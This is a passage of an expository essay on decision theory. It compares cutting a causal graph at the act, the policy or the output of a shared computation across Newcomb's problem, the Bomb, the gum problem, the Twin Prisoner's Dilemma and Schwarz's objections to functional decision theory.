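Defenders of the policy cut answer that the Bomb describes the one unlucky case in a trillion trillion. If that many people face the predictor with the Left policy, about one of them burns and the rest each save $100. MacDermott and colleagues give a related argument about commitment. Before facing Transparent Newcomb, an agent who follows CDT or EDT would pay up to $979,010 to bind themselves to taking one box if the million is there. Someone who acts as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act gets the same benefit without paying.

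Guaranteed Payoffs can also seem too strict in cases without a bomb. Suppose a perfect predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin: you get $2 if it lands heads and owe $1 if it lands tails. Nobody can enforce the debt, and the predictor will pay only if you are someone who would pay after losing. People who would pay gain $0.50 on average (0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1), and everyone else gains nothing. But once the coin has landed tails, paying is a certain loss of $1, so the principle forbids it, and nobody who follows it can profit from the bet. Many people would pay here, though it's hard to tell whether they would pay because of the average gain or because they think people should honour their debts.

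The obvious reply to any argument from averages is that the agent knows which case is actual. The $990,010 is an average over people who see a full box and people who see an empty one, but the agent in front of a full box is not choosing for the others. The commitment argument has the same weakness, because binding oneself beforehand helps to cause the prediction, but acting later as if one had been bound does not. In Transparent Newcomb, Schwarz lets the agent see both sums, so the agent has no uncertainty to average over.

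Some defenders deny that the agent knows which case is actual. If the predictor works by simulation, someone looking at a full box might be the simulation, and taking one box in the simulation causes the real box to be full. If the simulated agent cares about the real one's winnings, even a cut at the act favours taking one box once the probability of being simulated exceeds about 0.1%. Demski considers requiring agents to have accurate probabilities of being simulated. In the Bomb, however, Left is better only if your probability of being the real person is below about one in ten million. Someone already sure of taking Left could be that confident of being simulated, because real people with the Left policy almost never see a bomb. Someone who expects to take Right should think they are about as likely to be real as simulated. This reply also doesn't apply to predictors who don't simulate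 anybody.

MacAskill suggests reconciling theories of acts with theories of policies by treating them as answers to different questions. One can extend this by classifying decision theories according to where in the graph they evaluate an intervention. A pluralist might then say that one-boxing is the best disposition, two-boxing is the best act, and rationality includes both standards even when they conflict. This describes the disagreement fairly, but an agent facing the boxes still has to choose whether to take one or both.

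Demski rejects the truce. In *Coherent Care*, a decision problem tests a whole decision procedure, and may run it on several different observations. The procedure's score is its average result, and updateless agents score higher by this standard. Demski adds that an agent's parts normally serve a common purpose, so good advice should not set the person who sees a full box against the person who might have seen an empty one. This idea is attractive when both might still have something to gain, but less so for the person looking at the bomb, who gives up everything for people who turned out not to exist.

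Demski also identifies a drawback of the updateless approach. CDT and EDT can use the agent's current probabilities, but an updateless agent needs a prior, a set of probabilities from before the observations. In the examples above, the problem description supplies one. For a real person, it is far from clear what the prior should be, or how much of what they have learned, including mathematics, it should contain.

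In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) accepts that a theory's record of making people rich matters, but denies that it vindicates EDT, because EDT's success in Newcomb's problem does not carry over to other cases. The policy cut does better on this test, since it recommends chewing the gum as well as one-boxing. But its success still depends on which cases one counts. A person who has seen the bomb does worse by following the policy cut, which comes out ahead only if the score includes people who never saw one.

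### Setting a disposition that somebody has already read

A single node for the disposition leaves out the passage of time. Suppose the predictor scanned the agent yesterday, and divide the node in two:

Yesterday's disposition → Prediction → Contents of the box

Yesterday's disposition → Today's disposition → Choice

An agent who resolves today to be a one-boxer sets today's disposition, which does not affect the contents of the box, so two-boxing still yields $1,000 more. Only a cut at yesterday's disposition gives one-boxing its $979,000 advantage. Someone deliberating yesterday, before the scan, could have made that cut, and under CDT they should have become a one-boxer if they could. The two sides disagree about what to tell someone who starts thinking about the problem today.

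Spohn's idea of a commitment that one discovers by deliberating could apply to this person. You have probably believed for years that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever considering the question, and you could have been committed to taking one box in the same way. The predictor would then have noticed your steady rationality. This may well be true of some people. But someone who was wavering yesterday and makes up their mind today had no commitment for the predictor to notice, so the argument gives them no reason to take one box.

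A comment on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes a similar point about programs. To take both boxes, a program must execute some instruction, and a predictor who had read the code would have found that instruction and left the box empty. The commenter concludes that only dispositions matter. If the predictor is perfect, the argument shows that nobody takes both boxes and finds the million, which two-boxers already accept, but it doesn't show that taking one box affects the program's code. If the predictor is fallible, the argument is weaker still, since one two-boxer in a hundred finds the million.

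One can avoid the question of control by changing the standard for acts. David Gauthier held that a disposition is rational if people who have it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other, and that an act is rational if it expresses such a disposition. The agent then has to act as the best disposition would have them act, but does not have to choose the disposition they had earlier. In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, the philosopher Justin Fisher repairs Gauthier's view. He concedes that intuitions about cases do not favour it over CDT, but argues that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. He may be right if those purposes are praising and training people whose choices others can foresee, but an agent already facing the boxes wants advice, and it is too late to train them.

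Fisher also has to specify when the relevant disposition exists. He places this "critical point" before the agent's visit to the predictor, which works for the standard story. But if the predictor took all its measurements before the agent was born, the agent had no disposition to measure, and setting one later would not change the prediction.

Two-boxers can consistently wish that they had been one-boxers yesterday and still take both boxes today, just as someone might wish for better genes. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes a reply to this comparison. If a predictor rewarded genes, the loser would envy the winner's genes, but in Newcomb's problem the two-boxer envies only the one-boxer's choice, which the two-boxer could also have made. This is a real difference from the gum problem. But a two-boxer who had taken one box today, with yesterday's scan unchanged, would have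 left with $1,000 less.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating one-boxing as something like cooperation with one's past self, which gives the same recommendations without presenting them as a theory of rational choice. This makes sense of people who keep a resolution after the reason for it has gone. But somebody who made no resolution yesterday has none to keep, and for them, as in the divided graph, the prediction is upstream of everything they can still set. To connect their deliberation with the scan, a one-boxer would have to show that what they are deciding today is the same thing the predictor worked out yesterday.

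## Cutting at the output of a shared computation

Someone facing the two boxes today cannot change what the predictor read in them yesterday. Yudkowsky argues that today's deliberation and yesterday's prediction are still connected, because both compute the answer to the same problem. He outlined timeless decision theory (TDT) in essays in 2009 and set it out at length in 2010. TDT and its successor, FDT, cut the graph at that answer. The answer to a calculation has no date, so cutting there avoids the difficulty about yesterday's disposition and today's.

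### Two calculators

Suppose one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment. No signal could pass between them in time. You have inspected both transistor by transistor and are sure they work, but you have not done the multiplication. Someone you trust tells you the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

Given what you know, each number has a 50% probability of appearing on each display. If the displays were independent given that knowledge, there would be a 25% chance of the first number appearing in Mongolia and the second on Neptune. But you know this will not happen and, as Yudkowsky points out, you would not pay even ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if it does.

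An ordinary causal graph cannot represent this correlation. The displays have common causes, such as the factory that made both calculators, but you have already observed the complete physical state those causes produced. By the causal Markov condition, no correlation should remain, yet you can still learn about one display from the other. Two copies of a letter do satisfy the condition, because once you have read the original, you learn nothing more about one copy by opening the envelope that holds the other.

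Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication:

Factory → Mongolian calculator → Mongolian display

Factory → Neptune calculator → Neptune display

Mongolian display ← Result of 678 × 987 → Neptune display

The new node represents your uncertainty about arithmetic, so someone who could see every logical consequence of their beliefs would not need it. Yudkowsky does not claim that numbers exist in a separate realm and act on the displays.

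This argument is convincing about what to believe, but it does not yet show that anyone should choose as if setting such a node. Yudkowsky accepts that one can use these graphs without adopting TDT.

### A decision as the result of a calculation

Yudkowsky applies the idea to Newcomb's problem by imagining an agent, Andy, whose mind runs on a computer, so he can be copied exactly. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., puts the copy through the whole experiment, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m.

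Andy at 7 a.m. → Copy's choice → Contents of the box

Andy at 7 a.m. → Andy's choice

Copy's choice ← Output of Andy's computation → Andy's choice

An observer could know Andy's complete state at 7 a.m. and still be unable to work out what he will do. The observer would then learn what is in the box from Andy's choice. The self-knowledge that the tickle defence relies on doesn't necessarily remove this correlation, because one can know everything that goes into a calculation without knowing its answer.

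Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the resulting method. The agent draws a graph that includes the unknown results of known computations, updates on the starting state of its own decision-making, and then compares options by setting the output:

U(a) = Σₒ u(o) P(o | do(Output = a))

Setting the output changes the agent's act, the copy's act, and anything else that depends on that output. In Newcomb's problem, this cut gives the same expected payoffs as a cut at yesterday's disposition, so TDT takes one box.

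The formula still requires surgery. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, another essay from 2009, explains why with a case that can be stated in dollars. An agent who always takes the best option is choosing between $7 and $6. If the agent simply supposes that it takes the $6, it can infer that the $6 must be worth at least $7, since otherwise it would not have taken it. Surgery deletes the arrows into the output, which blocks this inference from a supposed choice to the reasons for it. TDT's method is therefore closer to CDT's than to EDT's, although TDT makes the cut in a different place.

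### Two arguments against cutting at the act

In Yudkowsky's first argument, a causal theorist called Bob watches a thousand of the predictor's games. Whenever a player takes one box, Bob correctly expects that box to be full. When his own turn comes, he calculates as if his choice had no connection with the prediction. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should think he is a special case.

The difference could cost Bob money. Suppose the opaque box was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and that a third button takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that pays $500 if the opaque box is full. Pressing this button means taking both boxes, so the opaque box will almost certainly be empty and Bob will lose his $100. But if he uses the 63% figure, he will value the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215.

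Bob can avoid this mistake by taking account of what he expects to do. If he is nearly sure he will take both boxes, he should think there is about a 1% chance the box is full, which makes the bet worth −$95. Yudkowsky replies that Bob would have to change his prediction if he tried taking one box just to see what happened. A TDT agent could keep the same prediction and test it.

The charge of special treatment is weaker than it appears, because Bob can use the full graph for all his beliefs, including those about himself, and cut it only to compare his options. A TDT agent similarly deletes the arrows into its own output, though it would keep them when predicting somebody else.

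The second argument is that Bob imagines an impossible world. When he imagines taking one box and finding it empty, he supposes that the same computation gives "one box" when he runs it and "both boxes" when the copy runs it. This is like supposing that 678 × 987 is 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune.

TDT agents also imagine impossible worlds, because a deterministic computation has only one possible output, which makes every option except the one the agent will choose impossible. Yudkowsky answers that the agent doesn't yet know which options are impossible. Similarly, mathematicians could reason sensibly about Fermat's Last Theorem being false before anyone had proved it. Bob, however, already knows that he and the copy cannot differ.

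This difference is real if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's computation. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, a one-boxer could find an empty box, though this is unlikely, and the argument is much weaker. Yudkowsky represents such a predictor with an arrow from the agent's computation to an imperfect prediction, and admits that his reasoning for this is somewhat ad hoc.

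Yudkowsky also has the causal theorist reply that the proper way to test what an act would achieve is to imagine a force, unknown to the predictor, pressing the button. If the force pressed the one-box button for a person whom the predictor expected to take both boxes, that person would get nothing. If it pressed the two-box button for a committed one-boxer, that person would gain an extra $1,000.

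The test isolates the effects of the act, but we learn little from it about choosing, because the agent does not choose what the force does. Schwarz's example of the twitching arm raised the same problem. In TDT's test, the agent does choose, trying the other option out of curiosity. But the curiosity is then part of the computation the predictor studied, so we can't conclude from a good result that the act produced it.

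Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case that puts more pressure on the causal theorist. It is a version of the story about Death, Damascus and Aleppo in which Death predicts perfectly. The agent is in Damascus, can flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and values survival at $1,000,000. Let q be the agent's probability that Death will be in Damascus. A cut at the act gives:

U(stay) = (1 − q) × $1,000,000

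U(flee) = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Whatever q is, the better of these is worth at least $499,500. Now somebody offers the agent, for $1, a truly random coin whose result Death cannot predict. Using it to choose a city gives a 50% chance of survival and a 50% chance of having to pay for the journey:

U(coin) = $500,000 − $500 − $1 = $499,499

An agent that uses the causal calculation therefore rejects the coin, although it knows that it will certainly die without it. Cutting at the output gives $0 for staying, −$1,000 for fleeing and $499,499 for the coin.

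Hardly anyone would turn the coin down, so refusing it is a more serious problem for a simple cut at the act than losing money to a predictor who rewards one-boxers. But this doesn't show that the cut belongs at a computation, because Sandgren and Williamson's repair could also lead a causal theorist to buy the coin if the laws of nature guarantee that Death's prediction is right. Their repair excludes outcomes that would certainly break those laws.

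### Why the gum problem comes out differently

The output node is upstream of the act, as the gene is. Yudkowsky avoids repeating the mistake of cutting at the gene by separating which computation a person runs from what that computation outputs.

Yudkowsky first asks how the correlation between gum and the CGTA gene could survive once people have read the second study. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would chew, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. So Yudkowsky supposes that people without the gene follow EDT (computation E) and avoid gum, while the gene makes its carriers reason differently (computation X), which leads them to chew.

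Gene → Which computation a person runs → Chewing → Death

Gene → Death

Output of E → Chewing

Output of X → Chewing

No arrow runs from the gene to either output. The gene determines whether someone runs E or X, much as a factory determines whether a calculator multiplies or divides, but it doesn't change the answer either computation gives.

A cut at the gene would again make chewing look deadly, but a cut at the output of X keeps the gene fixed. If X gives "chew", 89% of the people who run it die, and if it gives "abstain", 99% die. For E, the figures are 8% and 11%. "Chew" is the better output in both cases, so a person who doesn't know which computation they are running can still see that they should chew.

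This gives the upstream view the stopping rule it needed to meet the regress argument. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* treats upbringing and education in the same way as the gene. They determine which person makes the decision, but what that person decides is up to them. The agent updates on these influences and holds them fixed. However, the rule depends on a clear division between the computation and its answer, and a gene that caused a lapse of attention halfway through the reasoning would be hard to place on either side.

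In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, EDT goes wrong in a way that self-knowledge cannot fix. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either the house is free of termites and the homeowner would pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and the homeowner would refuse.

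For a homeowner who has received the letter, paying is proof that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. Suppose that the chance of termites was 1% to begin with. A cut at the output of the homeowner's reasoning about the letter leaves that chance alone:

Expected cost of "pay" = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Expected cost of "refuse" = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

FDT therefore refuses, as does CDT. The output affects whether the letter arrives, but not whether the house has termites.

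### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The case that best separates a computation from a policy involves two copies of one agent. You and your twin reason in exactly the same way, but sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each of you must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about their own winnings. Yudkowsky and Soares give these payoffs for you:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
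| You cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same.

The recommendation depends on what it means to set your policy. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* distinguishes a physical reading from a logical one, using twins that are programs with identical source code. A compiler turns the code into a policy for each twin. On the physical reading, setting your policy changes the result of compiling your own copy:

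Source code → Your policy → Your act

Source code → Twin's policy → Twin's act

Your policy has no causal effect on your twin's, so the probability that your twin cooperates is the same whatever you do. Defecting therefore pays $1,000 more, just as two-boxing does when the cut is at the act. Moving the cut from the act to the policy makes no difference here, because nobody has read your policy and acted on it.

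On the logical reading, setting your policy changes what that source code compiles to wherever anyone compiles it:

Your policy → Your act

Your policy → Twin's policy → Twin's act

Cooperating is now worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues define FDT as updateless CDT with a graph that represents both logical and physical dependence. The table compares the theories on the three main problems, without considering the tickle defence.

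| | Gum problem | Newcomb's problem | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Abstain | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Chew | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | Chew | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Chew | One box | Cooperate |

Both readings describe something a programmer could do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, accept that someone who can edit one program after the copying should make it defect. But someone writing the code that both programs will run should make it cooperate. An agent that is still deliberating is doing neither. Writing the shared code seems the wrong description because that code already exists, and editing one program seems wrong because the agent can't reach a conclusion that its twin fails to reach.

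I can infer my twin's cooperation from my own, but FDT goes further and treats my decision as settling what my twin does. A causal theorist would say this again confuses resolving my uncertainty about something with causing it. FDT has a stronger reply here than it did for dispositions, because a disposition already existed when the agent began to deliberate, whereas both twins are still deciding what to do. But neither twin affects the other, so someone who thinks that only effects count will still defect.

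### Supposing that a calculation has a different answer

If a computation gives "one box", it does so as a matter of logic. Asking what would follow if it gave "both boxes" is like asking what would follow if 678 × 987 were 669,168 instead of 669,186. No accepted rule determines what else would have to change.

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, makes this point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars.

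Soares and Fallenstein show how this can break an algorithm that searches for proofs of statements like "if the agent chooses this option, it gets this outcome", starting with the best outcomes. Suppose the options High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a trivial program that always chooses Low. One can prove that the agent does not choose Medium. Standard logic counts a conditional as true when its first half is false, so one can also prove that if the agent chooses Medium, it gets 3. The algorithm may then recommend Medium as the best option.

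The algorithm avoids this problem when it evaluates its own choice. If it found a proof that it would not choose some option, it would conclude that the option led to the best outcome and choose it, which would make the proof wrong. So no such proof exists if the mathematics is consistent. However, the method works only when the outcomes can be proved, and most decisions involve uncertainty.

Cutting the graph requires no proofs, because one sets the output and recalculates whatever is downstream. But somebody first has to supply the logical arrows, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe learning these from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They argue that people reason this way fairly well in practice, as when mathematicians consider what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, or when someone notices that another person is predicting them.

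That is reasonable evidence that the reasoning is possible, but it doesn't show which answers are correct. MacDermott and colleagues call this an epistemic problem, meaning that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what it needs to know. We can estimate the effect of an act or a physical policy by assigning it at random, but no experiment can assign a different answer to a fixed calculation.

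Schwarz adds that the supposition may leave the agent with incoherent probabilities. An agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that FDT does not give that answer. But an agent with coherent probabilities who is certain of some facts must also be certain of what they entail. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility from simpler rules about preference, also applies to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

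There are two ways to avoid impossible suppositions, but each has a drawback. Schwarz asks why the agent should not suppose instead that they are the kind of person who chooses a given option, which is an ordinary possibility. This would be enough for a predictor who has studied the agent, but it would not change what a twin does unless the agent also supposed that the twin was a different kind of person, and one would then need a reason for changing both. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that conditioning on one's policy, without updating on observations, may be an adequate substitute for FDT. This needs only statistical data, but in the gum problem the policy of chewing is evidence of the gene, so the agent again needs the tickle defence.

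### Which processes run the same computation

A shared computation is easiest to identify when the programs are identical. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor doesn't run the agent's algorithm.

Yudkowsky's partial answer is that a quick calculation can reliably predict a slow one. The young Carl Friedrich Gauss is said to have seen at once that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. A pupil who added them one by one would have reached the same answer. A predictor could similarly ignore details that make no difference. If 999 out of 1,000 simulated Andys take one box in rooms of every colour except green, the real Andy will probably do the same in a green room.

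This makes it plausible that a predictor can depend on an agent's reasoning without copying it. It also makes the boundary vague. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, let r be the probability that the other player's act matches yours:

U(cooperate) = r × $1,000,000

U(defect) = r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000

Cooperating is better whenever r is above 50.05%. If the other player is a stranger who went to the same university as you and has read the same books on decision theory, your choices may well match more than 50.05% of the time. But FDT should count only the part of that correlation that comes from shared reasoning. It should ignore any part that comes from similar upbringings, just as it ignores the correlation due to the gene. Nobody has a method for measuring the two parts, and at these stakes a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can change whether you should cooperate.

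*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges gaps of this kind, including how to handle computations that are only loosely correlated and computations that reason about others without simulating them. CDT also has some trouble finding the right graph, but in its case people know what sort of experiment would help.

### Schwarz on whether FDT gives good advice

Schwarz also thinks that some of FDT's recommendations are plainly wrong. Suppose you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and were certain that nothing similar would ever happen to you again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because a reliable blackmailer would probably not have targeted someone who refuses to pay. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, but concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

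This objection is really to ignoring observations, as in the Bomb, and it applies equally to updateless CDT. Another of Schwarz's examples concerns the shared computation itself. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. You have reason to believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you might never have existed.

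Suppose that existing is worth 100 units to you, that having a child would cost you 40, and that there is a 50% chance that your father followed FDT. A cut at FDT's output gives:

U("have a child") = 100 − 40 = 60

U("do not") = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

Under FDT, you should therefore have the child. If you instead cut at your own act or policy, on the physical reading, you compare 60 with 100, because nothing you do now will affect your father. You already exist, so following FDT makes you miserable for the sake of something you cannot lose. A defender of FDT can reply that people who refuse to have the child are less likely to have been born, but this doesn't help someone who already exists.

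The example also casts doubt on the claim that FDT agents do better, because among people who face this choice, those who follow CDT have better lives. Schwarz accepts that FDT agents may do better if we count the situations they avoid, such as being blackmailed, but points out that even this depends on the environment, since somebody might set out to punish FDT agents.

Schwarz also explains the appeal of cooperating with a twin by pointing out that most people care about others. If you value your twin's winnings as much as your own, cooperating gives a total of $2,000,000 instead of $1,001,000 if your twin cooperates, and $1,001,000 instead of $2,000 if your twin defects. CDT then recommends cooperation without any change to the graph. This may well explain the appeal, but it doesn't answer the original problem, which stipulates that the twins are selfish. CDT also still recommends two-boxing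 in Newcomb's problem, though Schwarz considers that problem too rare to matter much.

### An agent without a single action node

The causal approach also has a modelling problem, because cutting at the act requires a graph in which the act is a single variable. Soares and Fallenstein object that a sufficiently detailed model of an agent would contain no such variable, only a large collection of transistors or neurons. Grouping some of them and labelling the group "the agent's action" is even harder if the agent is spread across several machines.

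A simpler model treats the act as one node, but this may leave out something that matters. In one example, a computer might overheat, and some actions take more computation to choose than others. The heat comes from the deliberation, so a graph that begins at the action omits it. The sleepless week before the speech was a human case of the same problem, and the remedy there was to cut at the decision instead of the performance. That remedy helps less here because the computer heats up while it is still deciding.

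Soares and Fallenstein do not think this favours their own approach, because a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm also has to combine many physical parts into one variable. It also has to separate the algorithm from the machinery that runs it and find every other place where the algorithm is running. They consider this much harder than finding the action.
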